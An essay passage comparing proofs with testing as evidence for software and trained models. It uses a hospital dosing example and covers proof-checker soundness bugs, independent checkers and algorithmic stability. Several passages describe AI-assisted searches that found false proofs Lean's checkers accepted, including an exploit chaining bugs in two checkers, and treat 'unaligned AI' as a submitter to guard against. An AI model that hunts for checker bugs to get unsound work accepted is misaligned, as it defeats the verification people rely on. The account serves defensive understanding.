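An attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Suppose the dose network outputs 40 units for one combination of age, weight and blood results, which occurs in one patient in 100 million. The failure rate is negligible, and any feasible test would probably miss the fault. But anyone who discovers the combination and can alter a patient's record can cause an overdose at will. The proof of the two-line cap covers every request, including that one.

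The objection to relying on proof is that attackers and accidents need not stay within the specification. The "not a number" value gets past the dose cap, and the seL4 proofs do not cover information leaks through timing. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers in other fields can allow for an inaccurate model by making a structure stronger than the calculation requires, but software has no clear equivalent. Tests have an advantage here because they run on the real machine and can expose a false assumption in the proof. But they do so only if someone tries an input that triggers the problem, and Bentley's tests of binary search included no such input.

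Where its assumptions hold, a proof still rules out the worst case, which an average from testing cannot do.

### Any number of uses

A system with failure rate p survives N independent uses with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls towards zero as N grows. A proved program can't break its specification on any use, so its probability of meeting the specification doesn't fall as N grows.

People can still doubt a proof, but that doubt doesn't grow with the number of times the program is used. In a 2012 paper, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby analysed safety systems that contain a "possibly perfect" program. Its probability of perfection is the probability that it will never fail in the way its specification forbids. If an assessor has a 1% doubt about the proof and everything it assumes, that probability is 99%, so the chance of no such failure is at least 99% over any number of uses. It may be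 higher, because a program with a mistaken proof might still never fail in practice. The table compares this with a system whose failure rate is known to be one in a million.

| Number of uses | Chance of no failure at a rate of one in a million | Chance of no failure with a 99% probability of perfection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | at least 99% |
| 10,000 | 99% | at least 99% |
| 1 million | 37% | at least 99% |
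| 10 million | 0.005% | at least 99% |

For fewer than about 10,000 uses, the known failure rate gives the better guarantee. The proof's advantage depends on the software running for a long time or in many copies, and software often does both.

Probability of perfection also helps with the problem of shared failures. Suppose a reactor has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. System A is complicated and fails on one demand in 1,000. System B is simple, and there is a 1% chance that it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby showed that the chance of both failing on a random demand is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. They could multiply the two figures because whether B is perfect doesn't depend on how hard a particular demand is. Two failure rates can't generally be multiplied this way, because demands that are hard for one system may also be hard for the other. The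 calculation treats both figures as known, so if one misunderstanding could make both too optimistic, the assessor has to allow for that.

Passing tests is stronger evidence of reliability when the program may be perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo, whose 2013 result Salako and Muhammad extend, considered an assessor who knows only the probability of perfection and the test record. Suppose that probability is 90% before testing, and the program then passes some number of independent tests. Even in the worst case, it has a 97% chance of passing as many again, whereas Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer would give it 50%. Over an unlimited future, the worst-case chance of no failure is 90%. However, a single failure rules out perfection, and with no other information the worst-case chance of future success drops to zero.

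Littlewood and Strigini thought it would be hard in practice to assign a probability, such as 90% or 99%, that a proof is correct. They added that finding a proof wrong gives no information about the program's actual failure rate, which might be very low or very high. An estimate of how often proofs are wrong must also draw on experience with earlier proofs, so it relies partly on induction. But the comparison holds even if the figures are imprecise. With a 10% chance that the proof is wrong, there is still at least a 90% chance of ten million uses without a forbidden failure.

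Perfection is less plausible for most trained models. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) think it unlikely that a perfect model exists for a real-world application, because people find failures in such models too easily. That judgement concerns whole tasks, such as recognising pedestrians. The dose network could still stay within the 10-unit limit every time, even if it chose many unsuitable doses.

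### Parts and wholes

Proofs about the parts of a program can combine into a proof about the whole. The simplest example is Hoare's rule for running one program after another. Suppose {A} S {B} and {B} T {C} are true. If A holds at the start, then B holds when S finishes. T therefore starts with B true, so C holds when T finishes. The rule concludes {A} S; T {C}.

In the hospital, S might convert a patient's weight to kilograms, with a proof that the result is between 0.3 and 500. T might calculate a dose from that weight, with a proof that the dose is at most 10 units for any weight in that range. Together, the two proofs show that the combined program never calculates a dose above 10 units. If a programmer later rewrites S and proves the same range for the new version, the proof for T remains valid. The seL4 team's proof of integrity relied on a similar principle.

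Test results for parts don't combine as well as proofs do. Suppose a system has 100 parts, each has passed 10,000 tests, and the system fails if any part does. The tests put an upper bound of 0.03% on each part's failure rate, and adding the bounds gives a system failure rate of up to 3%. That figure depends on all 100 bounds being right, and each carries a 5% risk of error. With 20 parts, those risks already add up to 100%, which leaves no guaranteed confidence in the total. Each bound also applies only to inputs like those in the part's own tests, but in the finished system the inputs come from other parts. Engineers can avoid these problems by testing the whole system, but they may have to start over whenever a part changes.

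*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, reports that participants found it hard to use probabilistic guarantees in reasoning about larger systems, especially those that mix AI with traditional software. If a proof about a braking controller assumes that a trained model has detected every pedestrian, and the model detects 99% of them, the proof doesn't apply to the remaining 1%.

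Combining proofs has its own difficulties. The guarantee from one part must imply the condition that the next requires, and someone has to prove that it does. If S guarantees only a positive weight, the two proofs can't be combined. The parts may also affect each other in ways that neither specification mentions, for example by overwriting the same memory or together taking too long. Doubts can also add up. If 100 proofs each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is only about 37%. In practice the proofs often share a checker and a model of the machine, so much of the doubt is about those, and checking them carefully reduces it for every proof.

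### Theorems about averages

Learning theory provides proofs about trained models without examining their arithmetic. Its best-known results are probably approximately correct (PAC) bounds, from a framework the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. "Approximately correct" means the model's failure rate is at most some small number ε. "Probably" means this holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of examples.

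A simple PAC bound extends the calculation for failure-free tests. Suppose that training chooses one function from a list of H possible functions, fixed before anyone sees the data. A function with a failure rate above ε passes n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). The chance that any such function on the list passes them all is therefore at most H × e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

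ε = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, any function that passes all n examples has a failure rate no higher than this.

When the hospital tests a finished network on records not used in training, there is only one function on the list, and with δ at 0.05 the formula gives 3/n again. If the developers rely on the training records instead, they must count every function that training could have produced. A network with only 1,000 parameters, each stored in 32 bits, could be any of 2³²⁰⁰⁰ functions, so ln H is about 22,000. With 10,000 records, the formula then shows only that the failure rate is below 2.2, which is true of every probability. Researchers have found tighter bounds, but the example shows why a separate test set is useful.

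Similar theorems allow for some failures. Suppose the network's dose differs from the doctor's by more than one unit in 3% of 10,000 test records. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 4.2%.

Conformal prediction uses a related idea to attach a range to each prediction. The developers set aside 999 records and measure how far the network's dose is from the doctor's in each one. They take the 900th smallest of these errors, say 0.8 units, and report the network's dose for a new patient plus or minus 0.8. Suppose the new patient and the 999 earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. Then the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 900, and the range has at least a 90% chance of containing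 the doctor's dose. The argument works for any network, but a bad one will have wide ranges.

Both theorems are deductive, and their conclusions are about averages. Suppose one patient in ten is a baby. The ranges could contain the doctor's dose for 95% of the other patients and only 45% of the babies, and the overall figure would still be 90%. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a particular baby. The guarantees also depend on how the records were sampled, and they can fail under distribution shift, when new patients differ from earlier ones.

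Bensalem and colleagues propose using such results to obtain provable guarantees for safety-critical systems. They want to show that a trained model's error is at most ε with confidence greater than 1 − δ, where ε and δ are small. They don't expect to show this for a model on its own, so they add a monitor that decides whether to accept each output. To build the monitor, developers record how the network represents past inputs internally, group similar cases, and draw a box around each group. The monitor accepts an output if the new case falls in a box of cases the network got right, and rejects it if the case falls in a box of cases the network got wrong.

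One proposal is to prove a statistical bound on the error inside each box, and another on how reliably the monitor recognises which future inputs fall within the boxes. How tight the first bound can be depends on the number of cases in the box. If 50 fresh cases fall in a good box and the network gets all of them right, the bound on its error there is still about 6%. A monitor so strict that it rejected every input would make the system safe but useless.

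Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two bounds to future work. They accept that the result would be weaker than a deterministic guarantee that failures never occur, but they think such a guarantee is infeasible in practice because the surroundings are too uncertain. This uncertainty is a fair reason to want statistical guarantees, but it doesn't make them equivalent to proofs about every input. Participants in the NSF workshop noted that probabilistic guarantees can miss rare events, which are often what a safety specification is meant to exclude.

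### Faults outside the specification

A proof outweighs a test record only for the property it proves. The dose cap's specification is too weak, as the first two for sorting were. If a prescriber types −5, the program returns −5, which meets the requirement that the dose be at most 10. Nobody thought to require a dose of at least zero, so the proof doesn't rule out negative doses, but a tester who saw one would report it.

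People can recognise a wrong result without having written down what would make it wrong. A pharmacist who reads 50 of the network's doses might notice that it gives too much to patients with weak kidneys, even if the specification never mentions kidneys. The programmer can then add a requirement and try to prove it. Specifications often improve this way, which is a good reason to test a program that already has a proof.

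Some participants in the NSF workshop worried that overestimating the worst case could make a system so cautious that it became less safe. Lowering the maximum dose, for example, would make it easier to prove that patients won't be overdosed, but some might then receive too little of a drug they need.

The hospital should give more weight to the proof of the cap than to the network's 10,000 successful tests when judging whether the dose ever exceeds 10 units. The proof is almost no help in judging whether the dose suits the patient. The comparison with doctors' decisions is better evidence for that, even though it can only estimate how often the network goes wrong.

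## Whether trust in proofs itself rests on experience

Hardly anyone at the hospital will read the proof of the dose cap. The staff will trust the proof because a proof checker accepted it, and they will trust the checker because it has rarely been wrong. But a good record is inductive evidence, the same kind the hospital already has for the network. Computer scientists and philosophers argued about this long before anyone had verified a program as large as seL4, and there is now considerable evidence about where verified software and proof checkers go wrong.

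### Three objections

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that a written proof isn't enough to make mathematicians believe a theorem. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the theorem in their own work, which tends to expose errors. In one of their examples, American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results about the same mathematical object. They exchanged proofs, but neither group could find the other's mistake. Opinion shifted only when a third group's proof agreed with the Americans' result. De Millo and his colleagues argued that proofs about programs never go through the process that makes mathematical proofs believable, because program proofs are long and dull, and each concerns one program that will soon change.

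The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a letter that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that nobody decides this by holding an election. That is true, but it doesn't address the objection, which was about people's grounds for thinking that a particular proof is valid. Robert Pollack gave a better answer in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), which separates two questions. The first is whether a text is a correct derivation in a stated logic, which a proof checker can decide mechanically. The second is whether the theorem means what people intended, which human readers must judge, but they need to read only the theorem and its definitions. De Millo and his colleagues had doubted that a computer's verdict of "verified" could replace readers. On Pollack's account, it can replace them in checking the derivation, provided that people have good reason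 to trust the checker.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). Logical proof applies to abstract things, such as an algorithm or an idealised machine that always follows its instructions. A running program is a physical process, and only observation can show whether the machine running it behaves like the idealised one. Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee what will happen when a program runs.

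Ten researchers answered with a letter that called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and complained that he had misunderstood what verification was for. The logician Jon Barwise responded more calmly in 1989, treating the dispute as one case of a general question about how mathematics applies to the world. An engineer's calculation for a bridge also concerns an idealised bridge, and people still want the calculation. Fetzer was right that proof can't give certainty about a physical machine, but he didn't establish how much uncertainty a proof removes.

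Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) starts with a false alarm in October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon, which nobody had thought to allow for. Smith argued that every program works with a model of its surroundings, and that every model leaves out most of the world, but that the program's effects take place in the whole world. Because people write the specification in terms of the same model, a proof can show that the program fits the model but not that the model is good enough.

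Suppose a pharmacist fills the hospital's pump with a solution twice as strong as usual. The cap still returns at most 10, but the patient may receive 20 units of the drug. Verifiers can add the missing part to the model, as Wing does with her description of the environment. A proof that covered the pump would need a premise about the strength of the solution, which the hospital could check by scanning the label. This works for every gap that somebody has noticed, but it would not have worked for the moon, because nobody had noticed that gap.

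None of these writers denies that the conclusion of a valid proof follows from its premises, but their arguments lead to different expectations about where verified software will fail. If De Millo and his colleagues were right that unread proofs deserve little confidence, proved code should fail about as often as other code. Fetzer and Smith give no reason to expect that. If they are right, failures should occur mostly where the proved program interacts with something outside the proof.

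### Where verified software fails

Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr provided some of the first good evidence in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each have only one correct behaviour under the language standard. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code for at least one valid program.

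Yang and his colleagues used a testing tool called Csmith on several compilers, including CompCert, which has a proof in Coq. They found six cases in which CompCert silently produced wrong code. All six came from the front end, the stage that reads the source program, which had no proof at the time. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one kind of instruction. The next tool in the chain rejected the faulty code, so these bugs never produced a wrong program. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Yang and his colleagues tested the newer version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code, which was true of no other compiler they tested. Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's optimisation stages, which were proved, while the other compilers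 had many bugs in theirs.

Csmith's programs left out some features of C, such as floating-point numbers and dynamic memory, so the result doesn't cover those. But the proved stages of CompCert were much more reliable than their competitors, even though few people can have read its proof line by line. That is hard to reconcile with the view that a proof nobody reads adds little.

Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues looked for bugs in a harder kind of software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) examines IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. Through code review and testing the team found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users:

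| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unproved code connecting the proved program to the operating system and network | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Tools that ran the verification | 2 |

In one system, the connecting code assumed that a single read from the network would return a whole request, which is often but not always true. In another, if the automatic prover crashed, the build tool could accept an incorrect program. The team found no bugs in the distributed protocols, which the proofs covered and which are the hardest part to get right. They also built a toolkit to test the assumptions behind the proofs, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

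A more recent test used AI both to build a proved program and to attack it. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program for compressing and decompressing files, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so the project's other theorems are needed too. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt in April 2026 to break the program by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent running the attack wouldn't know the code had proofs and give up early.

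The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and executed the program 105,823,818 times. It found no memory faults in the proved code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. The runtime calculated the size of a block of memory with an addition that could wrap round to a small number, which is essentially the mistake in Bentley's binary search. The agent also found that lean-zip's archive reader, which had no theorems proved about it, could run out of memory because it relied on the content size recorded in a file without checking it.

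The 105 million runs weren't independent, because a fuzzer makes new inputs by altering old ones. If they had been, they would put the rate of memory faults in the proved code below about one in 35 million for inputs of that kind. The search was also mainly for crashes and memory faults, not wrong output. Still, fuzzers routinely find memory faults in ordinary C programs that do the same job, and here they found the faults in the unproved code on either side of the proved code.

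Suppliers and users can disagree about what such results mean. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* reported five vulnerabilities in three cryptographic libraries made by CE Labs. CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Both statements can be true if the bugs were in unproved parts of the libraries. But customers install the whole library, and the label "verified" is misleading if it leads them to stop testing the unproved parts.

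These bugs are where Fetzer and Smith would lead one to expect them. Their location also answers De Millo and his colleagues if the checkers are reliable, which became a serious question in 2026.

### False proofs that checkers accepted

A soundness bug in a proof checker lets it accept a proof of something false. One such bug puts every theorem in doubt, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Lawrence Paulson, who first developed Isabelle, acknowledges in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, that Isabelle has had soundness bugs, as have many other proof assistants. In 2026, such bugs were found faster. People working with Claude found seven in Rocq (formerly Coq). In July, Patrick Hulin found one in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to release notes from Lean (2026).

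A more alarming case came a few days later. The Collatz conjecture says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance and with no steps missing. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

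*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes, quotes at length from an account of the case by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect. The case involved two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. The older version of nanoda checked that part but omitted a different check, and the false proof exploited both omissions. Nanoda had been fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the argument to a short proof of "False", the statement that is false by definition, and Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of his report.

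Reducing the disproof to a proof of "False" made it clear at once that the checker was broken, whether or not the Collatz conjecture is true. A mathematician might otherwise have spent months looking for the error in a long disproof.

De Moura classed the fault as a bug in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Lean's ordinary interface would have caught the problem, so a user could reach the bug only by using a special program to send a definition straight to the kernel. An honest mathematician would therefore have been very unlikely to trigger it by mistake, but a system that searches for anything the checker will accept could find it.

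More repairs followed. Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list five definite soundness faults, including the July ones. The recommended procedure for checking a suspicious proof protected people from three of them, and also running an external checker such as nanoda protected them from the other two. Lean's notes of 21 August 2026 list more faults, some of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported using the company's internal models.

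In September, *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, described a different kind of fault. For one extreme input, Lean's logical definition of a text-handling function gave one answer and the compiled version gave another. Trail of Bits used that contradiction to produce a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault. Lean lets users settle some steps by running compiled code, and a proof that does so carries an extra axiom, which amounts to assuming that the compiler is correct. This was a failure in the trusted base, but anyone who asked Lean to list the theorem's axioms could see the extra one.

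### What independent checkers add

The usual safeguard against bugs in one proof checker is to run several. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of Lean's kernel is unlikely to be present in another. But separately written programs can still fail on the same inputs, as they did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

The record for 2026 is mixed. Nanoda rejected two false proofs that an OpenAI agent had built using one of the August bugs. But it accepted a false proof that used another, because it made the same mistake as Lean's own kernel in deciding whether an expression was a proposition. Lean's developers believed that a third checker, lean4lean, did not have that bug. Nanoda did not have the July bug, but lean4lean did, because its programmer had translated the relevant part from Lean's kernel.

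Different checkers can also rely on the same underlying software. Lean's August release repaired a memory fault in the runtime that could have led to a proof of "False". It also moved to a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because older versions sometimes gave wrong results. Even a carefully written second kernel might repeat GMP's errors if it used the same library, but a kernel that did its arithmetic another way would catch them.

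The Collatz case did not require the checkers to share a mistake. According to Lean's release note of 28 July 2026, the nature of the kernel bug made it possible to write a proof that also exploited an unrelated bug in the external checker. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that each of five checkers has an even chance of containing an undiscovered soundness bug, and that these chances are independent. The probability that all five have one is 1/32, or about 3%. A mathematician's honest mistake is much less likely than that to get past all five, because it would also have to trigger every bug by accident. Somebody searching for a false proof needs only that the bugs exist and that a single proof can exploit them all. A long record of checking honest proofs can therefore overstate a checker's reliability against a determined search.

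Lean's guidance makes a similar distinction. It recommends its strictest procedure only for high-risk cases, such as prize competitions and unaligned AI. Someone first writes the theorem's statement in a trusted environment. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, in case it contains malicious code, and exports the bare logical steps. It checks that the theorem proved matches the trusted statement, and replays the steps through Lean's kernel, an external checker or both. Comparing the statements catches a correct proof of the wrong theorem, which running additional kernels would not detect.

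Another approach is to prove the checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes an independent checker, written in Lean itself, with proofs of correctness for parts of the kernel. The work exposed a soundness bug, which Lean's developers fixed. Proving a checker correct replaces trust in its code with trust in a specification and in whatever checked that proof, so it doesn't end the regress. But it does examine the code in a different way from testing, and any remaining errors must have escaped that examination.

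### Seventeen million lines

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and mathematicians had to decide how far to trust it. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeros of a function that helps to estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

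It took a day for the Lean and Mathlib communities to declare "full confidence" in the proof. (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics in Lean.) The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

- Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors and got the same exported proof.
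- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers accepted the proof, including Lean's official kernel and others written in different languages.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT logged his own checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He reports that all 175,187 modules compiled, that nanoda accepted the full exported proof in under 28 minutes, and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check mattered because he used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the mismatch that Trail of Bits had found. A proof that exploited it by running compiled code would have shown an extra axiom. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but the result doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic, since many other people compiled the files and ran the checkers.

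Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with proofs of their own. According to the joint statement in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), these proofs show, relative to set theory, that the two checkers cannot accept a false proof. This addresses the worry that the logic itself might be inconsistent, which extra kernels for the same logic could not do. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. After the Collatz case, such a coincidence can't be ruled out. But the Riemann proof passed more checkers, some with proofs of their own, after a summer in which people had searched hard for such bugs and fixed the ones they found.

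The case is awkward for De Millo and his colleagues, since mathematicians accepted a theorem although no person had read its proof. Williams notes that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before. They were still working through it after Alpöge's proof had passed.

But people still did part of the work. Experts had examined the statement, the communities had agreed in advance on what would count as a successful check, and independent programmers had written the kernels. The social process had moved from the proof to the statement and the checkers, where Pollack would have put it. The proof still needs that process too, because mathematicians want to know why the hypothesis is true and can't learn that from a checker's acceptance. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for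 a solution, also requires that it appear in a qualifying outlet and win general acceptance, and that at least two years pass after publication, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

### Confining the induction

Defenders of proof can therefore concede that trust in proofs depends on experience. They reply that a proof confines this dependence to a base that is small, shared by many users and heavily tested. Each of these three claims needs some qualification.

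A kernel is small compared with 17 million lines of proof, but its own code is only part of what has to work. The August repairs to Lean's runtime and arithmetic library show that those have to work too, and a proof that runs compiled code also relies on the compiler. For a program in use, the rest of the trusted base has to be right as well.

When many proofs depend on the same checker, one bug in it threatens them all. But one repair also helps everybody, and people can recheck old proofs with the repaired version. If a proof still passes, it didn't depend on the bug. This is a practical advantage of having the whole argument in a file, and the Riemann proof shows that even an enormous file need not take long to recheck.

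"Much tested" is the weakest part of the reply. A checker that accepts valid proofs may still fail to reject an invalid one, and nearly all ordinary use consists of accepting valid proofs. Millions of accepted proofs may therefore provide as little evidence of soundness as the tests in Salako and Zhao's worst case, which could not detect failures. Better evidence comes from people who deliberately try to prove "False". In the summer of 2026 they succeeded often enough to show that earlier confidence in the kernels had been somewhat too high. Each repair since then has helped, but nobody knows how many such bugs remain.

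Even the proofs behind con-leche and con-ron rest partly on inductive evidence, because they assume that set theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of that strength can't prove its own consistency, so any proof of it must assume something further. Most mathematicians accept set theory partly because it makes sense to them, and partly because about a century of heavy use has produced no contradiction. The second reason is the same kind of reason the bus passenger has, though the record is much longer and many people have looked for a contradiction.

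The two kinds of evidence are still not equal. In CompCert, the distributed systems and lean-zip, the bugs were overwhelmingly in places the proofs didn't cover, which suggests that confining the uncertainty works. But this evidence is inductive too, and it comes from a handful of projects by skilled teams, so the pattern may not hold for every program called verified.

The hospital's cap and network both depend on a processor that could fail, compiled code that could contain bugs, and a pharmacist who could load the wrong solution into the pump. Trusting the cap's proof also requires a checker and a formal description of the programming language to be right, while trusting the network on its record requires future patients to resemble the 10,000 in the test records. An error in the checker would lower the cap's probability of perfection, but it could lead to a patient receiving more than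 10 units only if the two lines of code were also wrong. The network could exceed that limit even if every other component worked perfectly.

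## What it means for a learned system to behave stably

After 10,000 successful tests, the hospital's staff might call the dose network stable. That could mean any of four things, depending on what changes while the behaviour stays the same:

- If the training data change slightly, the trained model's predictions rarely change by much. This is algorithmic stability.
- If an input changes slightly, the output doesn't change by much. This is robustness.
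- If someone enters the same input again, the output is the same.
- If the system moves to new conditions of use, it behaves as it did in its tests.

Having one of these properties doesn't guarantee the others. Suppose a program copies the dose of the most similar past patient. Leaving out one of its 10,000 records changes very few predictions, so it has algorithmic stability. But it isn't robust, because two almost identical patients may have different nearest records, one with a dose of 2 units and the other with 9. A contrived training program could instead set every dose to 3 units if it receives an even number of records and to 7 if it receives an odd number. Either resulting model is perfectly robust because it ignores the patient, but the training program lacks algorithmic stability because leaving out one record changes every dose by 4 units.

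A formula that sets a dose at 0.1 units per kilogram always gives the same dose for the same weight. If nobody in the tests weighed more than 95 kilograms, every test dose was below 10 units, but a patient who weighs 150 kilograms will get 15. A program that picks a dose at random between 4 and 6 units behaves the same way in every hospital, but it may give the same patient different doses on Monday and Tuesday.

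A system can have all four properties and still be wrong. A model that always outputs 5 units is perfectly stable, but it is wrong for every patient who needs a different dose.

### Small changes to the training data

To define algorithmic stability, imagine training twice. One run uses n records and produces the function fₙ. The other leaves out one of those records and produces fₙ₋₁. Both functions then predict a dose for a new patient, X. The training algorithm is (ε, δ)-stable if

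P( |fₙ(X) − fₙ₋₁(X)| > ε ) ≤ δ

The probability covers the random draw of the records, the new patient, and any random choices in training. Both runs use the same random choices, so any difference comes from the missing record. If ε is half a unit and δ is 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that leaving out a record changes the new patient's dose by more than half a unit. The definition describes a training algorithm applied to n records from a particular population, not one finished model.

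Stability matters because a model's error on its training records is usually lower than its true error on new cases. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) showed in *Stability and Generalization* that the average gap between the two equals the average amount by which the error on a new case falls when that case replaces a training record. If each record has little influence on the model, this amount is small, and the training error is close to the true error. Suppose that leaving out a record never changes the error on any case by more than β. A replacement takes out one record and puts in another, so it changes the error by at most 2β, and the average gap can't exceed 2β.

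The program that copies the most similar patient's dose, called a nearest-neighbour method, shows what such results can do. Its training error is zero, because each record is its own nearest neighbour, so that figure is useless. The developers can instead predict each record from all the others and count the mistakes, which gives the leave-one-out error. Leaving out one of n records can change a new patient's dose only if that record was the nearest, and the chance of that is 1/n. If R is the true failure rate and R′ is the leave-one-out error, an inequality from Bousquet and Elisseeff then gives

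average of (R − R′)² ≤ 1/(2n) + 3/n

For 10,000 records the right-hand side is 0.00035, so the leave-one-out error has at least a 95% chance of being within about 8.4 percentage points of the true failure rate. This bound is loose, but counting every function that training could produce gives no bound at all here, because a nearest-neighbour method can fit any set of records. Stability arguments work because they depend on how the algorithm chooses a function, not on how many functions it could choose. Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2004), in *Statistical Learning*, proved that for algorithms that only minimise the training error, a form of stability is necessary and sufficient for the results to approach the best available function as the data grow.

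### Certifying stability by experiment

Many modern training algorithms are too complicated to analyse, so nobody has proved that they are stable. Researchers can instead run an algorithm on many data sets and see whether its predictions change, but Kim and Barber (2022), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, proved that this can't work reliably with limited data and no assumptions about the algorithm or the population.

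Kim and Barber's black-box test can run the training program on any data sets, real or invented, including ones chosen based on earlier results, but it cannot use the program's code. They require the test to be valid for every algorithm and every population, meaning that its chance of certifying an unstable algorithm never exceeds some error level α, such as 5%.

Suppose the hospital has n records and wants to certify its training program at that size, with α and δ both 0.05. Weight can take infinitely many values, so there is some weight, say 71.30462 kilograms, that the test will almost certainly never try. Imagine a second program that works exactly like the hospital's, except that it produces absurd doses when it receives n records and one of them has that weight. Suppose also that the weight appears in slightly more than 5% of data sets of size n drawn from some population. The second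 program is unstable in that population, so the test may certify it at most 5% of the time. But the weight is absent from nearly 95% of the data sets, and then the test can't distinguish the two programs. It can therefore certify the hospital's program at most about 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, of the time, even if that program is perfectly stable. A test that ignored the data and certified programs at random 5% of the time would do almost as well.

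With all the records in one training set, the hospital reaches this limit by training the program twice, once with a record missing, and comparing one prediction from each version. More elaborate experiments on the same records add nothing. Knowing that the fitted functions are simple hardly helps either. Kim and Barber found that the limit barely changes even if every model the algorithm can produce is a constant, because the difficulty lies in how the algorithm picks the constant.

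Kim and Barber's argument needs a value that the test never tries. If a record contains only a few yes-or-no answers, a test could try them all. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extended the result to data of any kind and added a limit on computing. Let B be the total number of records that the test feeds to the algorithm, so that B/n is the number of full training runs. Let δ* be the true probability that leaving out a record changes a prediction by more than ε. Then the chance of certifying a stable algorithm is at most

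α × ((1 − δ*) / (1 − δ))^(B/n)

For a perfectly stable algorithm, δ* is 0. With α and δ at 0.05, the bound becomes 0.05 × (1/0.95)^(B/n), where B/n is the number of full training runs. The chance of certifying the algorithm as stable is then at most 5.3% with one run and at most 8.4% with ten. A 50% chance needs at least 45 runs. The bound doesn't reach 100% until the 59th run, and 59 is also the number of failure-free tests needed to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%.

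This bound relies on the random choices that training usually involves, rather than on the rare weight. An algorithm could misbehave for only a small share of those choices, and a test with few runs would probably miss those cases. Luo and Barber proved a very similar limit for algorithms that make no random choices, under a mild condition on the population.

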